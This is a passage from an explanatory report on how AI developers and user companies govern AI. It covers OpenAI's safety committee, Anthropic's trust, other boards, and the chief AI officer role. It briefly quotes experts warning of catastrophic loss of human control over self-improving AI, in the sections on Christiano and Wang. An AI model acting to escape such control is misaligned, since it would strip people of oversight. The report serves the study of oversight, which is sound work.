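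Ordinary boards also have wide discretion. Directors can defend delaying a risky model as good for shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status matters most when the public interest and the shareholders' interest openly conflict. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. The directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to own the site, because his price was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a PBC could have considered more than the price.

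A PBC's directors may put safety first, but the public has little power to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code, directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the balance. In a listed company, that stake is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

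OpenAI's business has a stricter rule. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. They therefore don't have to weigh those interests when deciding whether to delay a dangerous release. Much depends, though, on which decisions they treat as safety decisions, because setting a launch date before a long security test ends is also a commercial decision.

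### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee that September (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, 2024). Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety and robustness of AI systems, has chaired it since then.

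The committee's present powers come partly from a dispute over who should control OpenAI. In December 2024 the company proposed a typical PBC alongside an entirely separate charity. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, says the charity would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC.

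The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the agreement with California set out the conditions for the recapitalization. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them. The safety committee stays with the Foundation. It can require stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds of the company's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends release and the CEO approves it. This power also covered GPT-6 Astra.

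The models belong to OpenAI Group and the committee belongs to the Foundation, so the two organisations had to agree on a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The agreement with California does not settle whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. In the second case, the committee's part-time directors would have to notice a problem before they could object.

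Kolter has unusually good access for a part-time director. He is allowed to attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other papers they get on safety and security. But he depends on managers' reports as much as the other directors do.

Kolter may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and Delaware required at least one more Foundation director to be off it within a year. The others can sit on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. California requires these directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, a modest remedy for having to both approve a business plan and judge its dangers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the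 business. His criticism is hard to test, because managers who expected a committee to refuse would fix the problem before asking, leaving little public evidence of the committee's influence.

Much of the committee's power may come from the attorneys general. OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and give 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. Senior managers must be available to meet the California office every quarter, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the agreement. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Few other companies have an outside official who can take them to court over a promise about AI safety. The arrangement could still end, because the Foundation keeps control only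 while it holds a special class of shares, which its board can decide to give up.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees have a less direct kind of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust normally has five members with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove some directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to start with one of five seats and gradually gain a majority. It gained that majority when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as its fourth director on a board of seven.

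According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's CEO directly. It also has no general power to stop a release. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them with people who would. Finding a suitable director could take weeks, and the model might be on sale by then. The board can amend the policy that gives the trust a vote on some Risk Reports.

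The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of the documents for Anthropic's 2026 share sale, describes a seven-member board on which the trust elects three directors, other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. The board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent before anyone can appoint or remove the seventh director. Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, the CEO's sister, on that committee. In a serious dispute with the founders, the trust could be sure of only three votes.

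A vacancy can have the same effect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board as it stood on 7 October, shortly before the listing. One of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors on each side, and the CEO had the deciding vote in a tie.

The share sale gave the founders more power over the rest of the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) reports that any four of the seven can control that block. This could help the founders resist impatient investors and delay a profitable model, but it also makes it hard for investors to remove founders who want to rush one.

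The seven co-founders can also dissolve the trust if they all consent and a majority of shareholders with voting rights approves, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay an advanced model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both groups would have a lot to lose from a long delay. NPR reports that each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion and that the staff together hold an estimated $232 billion. But a single founder who sided with the trustees could block the dissolution, so the trust is safer than it would be if a majority vote were enough.

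In 2023 Anthropic publicly called the trust an experiment and said it had included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. That is reasonable for an untried design, but the trustees always have to consider that they may lose their power if they use it too boldly.

Mowshowitz also questions the trustees' expertise, and thinks the trust looks suited to governance but not to AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and another trustee, Ben Bernanke, is a former head of the US central bank. This matters little if the trustees only pick directors, but a great deal if they have to judge whether a safety case is sound. The board's own safety and risk committee may do some of that work. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names its members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former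 White House official, both of whom the trust chose. If the board gave this committee the power to halt a release, Anthropic would have something close to OpenAI's arrangement.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes, even if the company's thresholds allow the release | Not directly; it can replace directors, who can stop it |
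| Who can overrule it | The Foundation's board could change its authority, with notice to California | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve it |
| What information it gets | The chair attends board meetings of the business and sees its directors' papers | Risk Reports, usually after the decision, and notice of some major corporate actions; trustees often attend board meetings |
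| Who outside can enforce the arrangement | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Mainly shareholders |

### Two people who changed sides in 2026

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He is a leading researcher on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He will attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation now has two directors, Christiano and Kolter, who do not sit on that board, the number Delaware wanted by late October.

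Christiano also works for the US government as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests leading AI models. According to the announcement, he will recuse himself in that job from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This avoids the obvious conflict of a government official helping to test the models of a company he also oversees, but it means the government can't use one of its best-known experts to evaluate any company's models. Recusal also doesn't remove what he already knows about OpenAI's rivals from his earlier government work.

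In a statement that Raj quotes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, the board member wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices in particular, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

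Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he has ties to the company. But having publicly described the danger in these terms gives him some protection against pressure to keep quiet, because his resignation would be news. He has one vote on the committee, so his influence will depend on whether the other members agree with him.

Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust. Few people have both the technical knowledge and the independence for such posts, and the same names come up often.

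Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was a trustee of the trust that oversees Anthropic. He left the trust and did not hold a company post while serving on it. In August 2026 he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei and managing relations with the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

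Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Cuéllar's departure left the trust with three members. The trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but get no shares, which is meant to keep them financially disinterested. A senior job at a company worth more than a trillion dollars could be worth far more than the trustee's fee. Nothing suggests that the prospect of such a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee, but trustees who can expect such offers have a reason to stay on good terms with the managers they oversee. Many governments make officials wait before they join a firm they used to regulate, and Anthropic could ask the same of its trustees.

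The trust has begun to fill its vacant seats. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers rely on ordinary boards. At Alphabet, which owns Google, the board's committees deal with AI alongside the company's other risks, and the councils that review Google DeepMind's models consist of managers and staff. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. Meta's audit and risk oversight committee has a similarly broad job, and Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg and Pau. Directors who refused to approve a model could lose their seats at the next election.

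Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors are freer to oppose the CEO than directors at companies that have one. Microsoft's board committee for responsible AI also covers the environment and public policy, and it mainly gives guidance. xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and has since become part of SpaceX, where Musk has shares with extra votes. The White House accord of September 2026, which Google, Meta and xAI signed, calls for a board committee on AI but is voluntary.

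Unlike OpenAI, none of these four companies has given a body outside the normal line of management a published right to stop a model. Zuckerberg and Musk could hold back a dangerous model more easily than almost any other chief executive, because investors can't outvote them, but nobody on their boards could easily make them do it.

### Boards of companies that use AI

The board of a company that uses AI built by someone else mainly has to decide how far to rely on it. In *AI Safety*, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, advise boards to find out first where the company uses AI and what could go wrong. Directors should then ask managers whether they tested each tool for safety, accuracy and fairness before using it, and which decisions a person still makes. The lawyers also recommend an AI governance framework, regular reviews and attention to industry rules. If the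 risk is high, directors should ask whether to use AI at all.

In a hospital that drafts patient letters with AI, directors might ask how often doctors correct the letters and whether anyone counts the mistakes that doctors miss. The advice dates from 2024 and is mostly that directors should be well informed. Boards could also set a few firm limits, such as requiring a doctor's approval before an AI system changes a patient's medication record. Such rules are more useful now that companies let AI systems complete tasks on their own, because a mistake can take effect before anyone notices it.

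More boards report overseeing AI, at least among the largest companies. The accounting firm EY found in 2025 that 40% of the Fortune 100 companies it reviewed had assigned AI to at least one board committee, up from 11% a year earlier. The share that mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications rose from 26% to 44%. Smaller companies are probably behind. The advisory firm ISS-Corporate found that just under a third of S&P 500 companies disclosed any board oversight of AI in 2024.

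These figures come from companies' disclosures to shareholders, so they may miss boards that discuss AI without disclosing it and include boards that only added a line to the audit committee's charter. "AI experience" can mean anything from researching language models to running a company that bought them. The rapid rise between 2024 and 2025 probably reflects better disclosure as well as better oversight, and nobody has shown that these companies have fewer AI failures as a result.

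One proposal would reserve a board seat for a director responsible for AI, who would know which questions to ask and could tell colleagues when a reassuring test result means very little. Delaware law allows this because a company's certificate or bylaws can set qualifications for directors. The certificate can also give one director more votes than the others. Without extra votes, one specialist on a board of ten can easily be outvoted, and the other nine directors may stop thinking about AI because they assume the specialist is doing it for them.

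Companies would also need to find suitable people. Reuel and Undheim (2024) point out in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that companies with their own interests hold most up-to-date knowledge of generative AI, and that this knowledge can go out of date within months. A director who has spent ten years at a leading developer may understand the models very well but find it hard to doubt former colleagues. That problem gets worse if the CEO chooses the nominee. A hospital or a bank may find the seat easier to fill than a developer would, since it needs someone who knows how AI fails on a ward or in a lending office, and many of those people have never worked for AI developers.

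## What a chief AI officer is asked to do

A company can also put its AI specialist in management instead of on its board. The usual title is chief AI officer (CAIO), an executive responsible for AI across the company. In most versions of the job, the officer has to get more of the company using AI and also stop the uses that are too dangerous.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Chief AI Officer Guidebook* (2026) is one of the most complete designs for the role of chief AI officer (CAIO). The institute, a public body, wrote it mainly for private companies and published it in March with a much longer *Practical Manual for Establishing a Chief AI Officer and Implementing AI Governance* (2026). Companies don't have to follow either document, but Japan requires its national government bodies to appoint a CAIO.

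### The Japanese design

The institute wants one executive, the chief AI officer, to fix the problems that arise when each department chooses its own AI tools. In such companies, corporate planning handles AI strategy, the chief technology officer handles the technology, and other executives look after data, security and the law. Two departments may pay for similar tools and check them to different standards, and the board has no one to ask about the company's use of AI as a whole.

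On the commercial side, the CAIO plans how the company will use AI, chooses which projects come first, measures the return on investment and trains staff. On the safety side, the CAIO keeps a list of every AI system in the company, sets rules for using them, assesses risks, checks suppliers and handles incidents. The institute doesn't expect one person to be good at all of this, so the officer gets a team, called either the AI Governance Office or the AI Enablement Team. Although the two names suggest different jobs, the same people would do both.

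The institute recommends that the CAIO belong to top management and report directly to the CEO. The officer chairs a company-wide AI steering committee of senior managers, which meets at least once a month to review new uses of AI, performance figures, incidents and complaints. The officer also reports to senior management about once a quarter and to the board at least once a year under the guidebook, while under the manual the quarterly reports go to the board as well. The manual's rule is safer because, with yearly reports, a company could introduce a risky system, discover a serious fault and withdraw the system between two scheduled reports, and directors would hear of it only if someone judged the incident serious enough to tell them early.

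The guidance is less firm about the officer's power to stop a project. The institute calls it "desirable" that the CAIO can suspend or block uses of AI that strongly affect people's rights or safety, so a company could follow most of the guidance without giving the officer this power.

### A hiring tool, from proposal to suspension

Suppose a large retailer wants to buy a system that ranks job applications. The institute treats AI that screens job applicants as high-risk because it can affect people's careers. The head of human resources (HR) proposes the system and so becomes the "business owner", the manager responsible for this use of AI and its results.

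HR then has to describe the proposal's expected benefit and start an AI impact assessment, a structured study of who could be harmed and how. Before any trial, HR, legal and diversity staff complete the assessment and decide on safeguards. A person must make the final decision on each applicant. The company must tell applicants about the system, let them object to its results, and offer a way to apply without it. The supplier has to explain where its training data came from and what biases it knows of, and the contract should give the retailer a right to audit.

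The retailer then runs a trial and records how accurate and fair the rankings are. When HR wants to use the system on real applicants, the business owner, the CAIO, the head of information security, and the legal and compliance staff decide together. The steering committee must also approve, because the system affects people's rights. Afterwards the company reviews fairness figures at least every quarter and watches for complaints and differences in rejection rates.

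Six months later, the figures show that the system is rejecting applicants over 50 far more often than younger people with similar experience. Staff tell the CAIO, who works with the security, privacy and business teams to find out how many people it has affected and whether the company has broken the law. She could suspend the system, change its settings, ask the supplier to test it again or have recruiters check more of its rejections. She wants to suspend it, but the head of HR has thousands of Christmas jobs to fill and would rather have recruiters check more rejections.

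It is hard to tell from the two documents who wins this argument, because they give different people final authority over closely related decisions.

| Decision | Who decides | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Business decisions in individual cases | Business owner | Both |
| Starting to use a system after a trial | Business owner, CAIO, security, and legal and compliance staff together | Manual |
| Using a system that affects rights or safety | CAIO and steering committee | Manual |
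| Whether to adopt high-risk AI from a supplier | CAIO | Manual |
| "Matters involving high-risk AI" and serious incidents | CEO | Both |

The head of HR could say that choosing between suspension and extra checks is a business decision, and therefore his. The CAIO could reply that the system is high-risk and affects people's rights. Both would be following the guidance. The manual tells companies to write down who is responsible for what in each case, and its example for approving a high-risk use makes the business owner "responsible" and the CAIO "accountable". The example is a sensible start, but it covers approving a system rather than suspending one, and managers often disagree about what those two words mean.

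The steering committee creates another difficulty. In an emergency the CAIO can suspend a system first and escalate afterwards, but otherwise she should take a halt through committee review. The guidebook mentions committee approval in the same sentence as her veto, but doesn't make clear whether the committee approves the use of the system or the veto itself. Because she chairs the main committee, she can keep a project she backed low on the agenda if she would rather not admit that it has gone wrong. If she does want a halt, she has to persuade a group that includes the main business divisions and, in this case, HR, so the man whose system is under review helps to judge it. The manual also lets each company choose whether the committee makes final decisions or only advises the executives above it.

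Internal auditors, who report to the board separately, are the best protection against a chief AI officer who neglects problems. The institute wants them to examine high-risk uses first.

The institute worries more about the opposite problem, that every decision will wait for the CAIO and slow the business down. It suggests target times for approving projects, a quicker route for low-risk ones, and a register that records the reason for each exception and how long it lasts. Target times could push reviewers to approve a risky project before they have finished checking it. The register would help directors, though, by showing how often departments had received exceptions.

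Requiring overrides to be in writing would strengthen the CAIO, as it would a developer's head of testing. If the CAIO suspended a high-risk system, it would stay off until the CEO turned it back on and gave the board reasons. The head of HR could still get the system restored, but would have to convince the CEO, who outranks them both.

### Why AI might need its own executive

The Japanese documents assume that existing executives can't handle AI well enough. Marc Schmitt of the University of Oxford tries to explain why in *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (2024, since revised). He argues that older business technologies carried out instructions that people had written in advance. A payroll program calculates wages by fixed rules, so if the rules are wrong, the company can find out who wrote them. An AI system's output is closer to a judgement, which nobody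 specifies in advance. He thinks three properties of AI follow from this.

He calls one of them "distributed accountability for judgment". If the retailer's system wrongly rejects a good applicant, the fault could lie with the company that built the model, the people who collected its training data, the HR staff who set it up or the recruiter who accepted its ranking. Another is "upstream governance", meaning that a company has to ask how a system was trained as well as who may use it. A model trained on the retailer's past hiring decisions may learn to favour the kind of person it used to hire. The remaining property is "non-stationarity". AI systems can become less accurate as the world changes, so a company has to keep checking them after approving them.

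Schmitt's main claim is that existing offices can handle each of these properties alone, but not all three together. If a company has trouble assigning blame but needs no control over training, the legal department can manage. If the company has to examine training but the system stays stable, the chief information officer can examine it once. If a system changes over time but it is clear who answers for its decisions, engineers can monitor it. When all three properties occur together, the work crosses every department's boundary and never ends. Several executives then have partial authority over each decision, and either nobody decides or whoever acts first does.

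The argument is plausible, but AI may be less exceptional than Schmitt suggests. He says that business software, the internet, cloud computing and mobile phones produced no lasting new place in top management because companies gave them to existing executives. Yet he also links the chief information officer to company-wide computing, the chief digital officer to digital business, and the chief information security officer to security threats, so companies have created new offices for new technical problems before. Banks have also used statistical credit scores for decades. Like AI systems, these learn from past data and can go out of date, and banks have generally managed them within their existing risk departments.

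### What companies do instead, and when the office works

Schmitt describes three ways a company can assign responsibility for AI. It can add AI to one existing executive's job, often with a hybrid title such as chief data and AI officer. It can share responsibility among several executives who coordinate through a committee. Or it can create a separate chief AI officer. Relying on existing executives avoids another senior salary and a dispute over who controls what, and it lets people who already have authority act quickly. But these executives have other work to do, may respond slowly to AI risks and may lack the right skills. Outsiders may also not know whom to hold responsible.

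He makes four predictions, which he calls propositions.

Companies are more likely to create a chief AI officer post when their use of AI has all three properties he describes, and each property strengthens the effect of the others. A company with a single stable AI tool has little reason to create the post.

Who takes charge of AI in a company depends more on who already has power than on how serious the AI problem is. An ambitious chief data officer who runs the systems that AI needs will probably take it over. If there are several strong executives, they will share it. A separate office is most likely if nobody is well placed to take AI on, or if the company's AI projects have little to do with any one executive's systems. Two companies with the same risks could therefore choose differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

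The most useful of the four predictions for anyone designing the office is that a CAIO improves AI governance only to the extent that the officer has a seat in top management, a budget and formal decision rights. Without them, the appointment may make things worse. Before the retailer had a CAIO, its legal department might have objected to the hiring system. Now the lawyers don't object because they assume the CAIO is dealing with it, but she can only write a memo. The head of HR ignores the memo and tells the board that the CAIO's office reviewed the system.

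The last prediction is that combined or shared arrangements should tend to give way to a separate CAIO as AI becomes more important to a company. The position may later disappear if laws, standards and experience make the work routine enough for other executives to take back.

These predictions are hard to test. Schmitt relies mainly on job titles, which don't show whether an officer can stop anything, and he says he hasn't directly tested the mechanisms behind the predictions. Fewer than one in four of the appointment announcements he examined mention governance or risk, which suggests that his warning matters. Even the Japanese design only partly meets his conditions. The CAIO has a seat in top management, and the CEO is supposed to specify the officer's staff and budget, but the right to halt a project is optional.

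### Can one person push AI and restrain it?

Schmitt gives the best reason for combining the two tasks. The department that uses an AI system gets the benefit, while the whole company bears the harm if the system causes a scandal or a lawsuit, so departments spend too little on safety. An executive who answers for both the gains and the damage has a reason to weigh both. The officer also sees projects early, when they are easier to change, and controls money that can pay for better testing. Staff may be more willing to report a problem to someone who has helped them than to someone whose only job is to reject projects.

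The gains from AI are much easier to see than the damage the officer prevents. If the retailer's system saves a million dollars in recruiters' time, the CAIO can report it that quarter. If she stops the system before it turns away a few hundred good applicants, she has only a cancelled project to show. The Japan AI Safety Institute tries to balance this by having her report on trustworthiness, security and governance as well as business value. But some of its suggested measures, such as the share of projects with a completed impact assessment, can be high even when the assessments are poor. A CAIO whose bonus depends on adoption would have even more reason to approve projects.

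The institute's manual also advises regulated industries against giving the CAIO's duties to the chief data officer, because the people who oversee AI should be separate from those who promote it. The same objection applies to the CAIO it recommends, who also promotes AI, so a bank that appoints one would still have this conflict.

The institute's advice for smaller companies is stricter on this point. In a company with up to several hundred employees, the chief technology officer or head of planning may act as CAIO, but an independent safety lead should then have the power to stop AI systems. In a start-up with up to several dozen people, the CEO or chief technology officer can do the job, and someone outside the product team should be able to stop a release. A start-up that followed this advice would have a clearer separation than a large bank that followed the main design. However, the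 start-up's safety lead may work closely with the founder and depend on him for her job, so the separation could be weaker than it looks. A large company could easily copy the idea by giving its chief risk officer the power to suspend high-risk systems.

Separation has drawbacks too. A person who only restrains AI gets the blame when something goes wrong and no credit when things go well, so refusing is the safe choice for her. But refusal or delay can also hurt people, as when a hospital spends a year debating a system that catches dangerous drug combinations and patients go without it. She may also hear about projects only after departments have spent money on them and are no longer open to big changes.

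Another option is to leave responsibility with the CEO, who already weighs profit against danger elsewhere in the business. The CEO has the seat, budget and decision rights that Schmitt thinks an AI executive needs, and so can't blame failures on a subordinate who lacks them. The board also knows whom to question. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the most serious decisions about models already go to the CEO, and the Japanese guidance gives the CEO the final decision on how much AI risk a company accepts.

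The CEO of a large bank can't supervise hundreds of AI tools. Schmitt points out that executives can give attention to AI only by taking it from their other work, and a CEO has very little to spare. Whoever prepares the CEO's briefing papers would shape most decisions, so the company would still have to decide whether that person should promote AI, restrain it or do both. The CEO may also be under more pressure than anyone else to show quick results.

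The best arrangement probably depends on what the AI is used for. One person can both promote and approve a tool that summarises meetings, because a mistake does little harm. If a system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment, someone whose success doesn't depend on adoption should be able to suspend it, and the CEO should settle any dispute. This is a judgement about incentives, and Schmitt lists the effect of different arrangements on AI incidents among the questions researchers still have to study.

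### The same title at banks and at Meta

Recent appointments at banks lean towards promoting AI use. According to People Matters' *Barclays appoints Anita Tanna as its first chief AI officer*, the British bank asked Tanna to speed up the use of AI across the group. She had been the CEO's chief of staff, and before that she worked mostly in equity sales. Tanna promised that Barclays would use AI "thoughtfully and responsibly", but the report describes no power to stop a project. The bank already uses more than 250 AI tools and models, and its chief information officer oversees AI strategy. Tanna's knowledge of the company and closeness to the CEO should help her get departments to cooperate, but outsiders can't tell whether she could overrule them.

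HSBC has a CAIO for the whole group, David Rice, and has appointed another for Asia and the Middle East, Laura Cao, who starts on 20 January 2027. The Standard's *HSBC appoints Laura Cao as chief AI officer* reports that she will lead technology and AI specialists and help the bank expand its use of AI "safely and at pace". Safety and speed will sometimes conflict, and the announcement doesn't cover who decides when they do. Cao has worked in data, analytics and AI for more than 25 years, so she may be better placed than most executives to question a technical team.

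Other banks don't use the title. Realtid's *Europas banker lyfter AI till toppen*, a Swedish news report, says the Spanish bank Sabadell has put a new AI unit under its strategy director, which is close to what Schmitt means by adding AI to an existing job. Sweden's SEB has no AI chief in its executive management and keeps the work inside its business units. The article also reports a warning that a CAIO without a budget or direct influence over business units easily becomes a figurehead, much as Schmitt predicts.

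Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has almost the opposite job. He runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the company's Muse models. According to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), the core group that builds them has fewer than 200 people, and Meta plans to invest between $130 billion and $145 billion this year, largely in infrastructure for its expansion. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

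A bank's CAIO works for a deployer and mostly decides how staff use AI, including models that other companies built, while Wang works for a developer and is responsible for making the model. He belongs to the first line in the three lines model, and if he delays a release, he delays his own laboratory's main product.

According to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), Wang wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without any constraints. He also said that companies would have to take "meaningfully different actions" to give people more control over how AI affects them. He may well be sincere, and a head of research who understands the danger is better than one who doesn't. But his job is to make Meta's models more capable, so the company also needs somebody outside his laboratory who can refuse to release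 a model.

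## How many firms have a chief AI officer

Estimates of the share of firms with a chief AI officer range from fewer than one in a hundred to three in four. The low figures come from counts of job titles, and the highest comes from a survey of chief executives. If the survey is right, most large companies now have one executive whom the board can question about AI, but if the title counts are right, responsibility for AI at most companies still belongs to executives with other jobs or to nobody.

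### Counting job titles

Schmitt has made the most careful count. He searched BoardEx, a database of directors and senior managers, for titles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 754 terms of office, each covering one person's time in one post. He removed 293 below executive rank (vice presidents and directors of AI, for example), 33 with no start date or one before 2010, and four research jobs. The remaining 424 terms were at 374 organisations.

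He sorted them by job title. A title that combines "chief", "AI" and "officer" and names no other field counts as a dedicated post. One that also mentions data, digital, technology or something similar counts as hybrid. A head of AI without "chief" in the title goes into a separate group of senior managers.

By August 2026, 258 organisations worldwide had an AI executive at chief level, up from 29 in 2022. Of these, 127 had a dedicated chief AI officer and 134 had an executive with a hybrid title; three had both. Adding heads of AI brings the total to 310. The growth began in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Appointment announcements and filings with the US securities regulator that mention the title also rose sharply from that year, so the increase isn't limited to one database.

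To find out which companies make these appointments, Schmitt followed 6,801 US companies between 2016 and 2025. His data cover 48,882 firm-years (one company in one year) and include only 70 first appointments. On average, about one company in 700 made a first appointment each year, and about 1% did over the decade.

He reports the differences between companies as odds ratios. For an event this rare, an odds ratio of 2 means that one group is about twice as likely as another to make an appointment in a given year. The ratio was 5.18 for technology companies and 2.49 for companies that already had a chief data officer or chief digital officer. The ratio for size was 1.60 per step on a logarithmic scale, so a company with ten times the assets of another had roughly three times the odds. Banks, insurers and health companies are prominent among the adopters, but being in a regulated industry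 made no significant difference once he allowed for size and technology.

The link with an existing data or digital chief suggests that companies that created a post for the last new technology executive do so again. It doesn't show which form the new post will take. Schmitt's theory suggests a hybrid title, but among 97 US adopters, those with a data or digital chief chose a dedicated chief AI officer slightly more often, by 56% to 43%. Fewer than 20 of the 97 had one, though, so the difference could easily be chance.

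Most of the new executives are not very senior, so the title has spread much faster than the standing Schmitt thinks the officer needs. Only 10% of the dedicated terms have board-level seniority in BoardEx. Schmitt also searched the whole history of Execucomp, a database of the top executives whom US companies name in their annual statements to shareholders, and found nine titles that mention AI.

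### What companies announce

Announcements give some idea of what companies want from these people. Schmitt coded 141 of them, from 134 organisations, by searching for keywords.

| What the announcement mentions | Share of 141 |
|---|---|
| Creating value (growth, revenue, products, customers) | 83% |
| Working across the organisation | 72% |
| Strategy and vision | 70% |
| Managing change (training, culture, adoption) | 55% |
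| Governance and risk (ethics, compliance, oversight, AI safety) | 23% |

About 32 announcements used any governance or risk language, and even that number is probably too high, because one keyword anywhere in the text was enough, including in the new officer's biography or the company description. For example, a bank that called itself "regulated" would have counted even if its chief AI officer had no duty to manage risk. Schmitt excluded the word "responsible" on its own because nearly every announcement describes someone as responsible for something.

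Announcements are partly advertising, though. A company may well give an officer the power to suspend a system and not mention it, because investors would rather read about growth. But chief AI officers describe their work much as the announcements do. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), more than 600 of them said their companies had created the job mainly to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption. The institute, IBM's research arm, describes ethics and governance as difficult issues that chief AI officers can help with, even where companies don't see them as the officer's direct responsibility.

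Of the same officers, about 61% said they controlled their organisation's AI budget and 57% said they reported to the CEO or the board, which is more authority than their job titles suggest. These figures are self-reported, and controlling the budget for AI projects does not necessarily include the right to stop one.

### Four counts that disagree

The Official Board's *AI Takes the lead* analyses the organisation charts of 45,000 companies with annual revenue above $100 million, counting only people who report directly to the CEO or are one level below that. In October 2025 it found 286 chief AI officers, or about 0.6 for every 100 companies. Among the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue, ProfessionLens found 24 with an enterprise-wide chief AI officer and 54 with a combined title.

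IBM's figures are much higher. IBM (2026) announced in May that 76% of surveyed organisations had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. The full study, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), surveyed 2,000 CEOs and equivalent leaders in 33 countries and territories.

| Source | Organisations | How it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt, August 2026 | Mainly listed companies and large private organisations, worldwide | Chief-level AI titles | 258 organisations |
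| The Official Board, October 2025 | 45,000 companies with revenue above $100 million | Chief AI officers in the top two levels below the CEO | 286 people (about 0.6%) |
| ProfessionLens | Fortune 500 | Job titles | 24 enterprise-wide (4.8%) and 54 combined (10.8%) |
| IBM Institute for Business Value, early 2025 | More than 2,300 organisations | Organisations' own answers | 26% |
| IBM Institute for Business Value, early 2026 | 2,000 organisations, median revenue $5.8 billion | CEOs' answers | 76% |

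If 76% of the Fortune 500 had a chief AI officer, that would be 380 companies. ProfessionLens's two groups total 78 companies, or 15.6%, even if they don't overlap. Four things could explain the difference.

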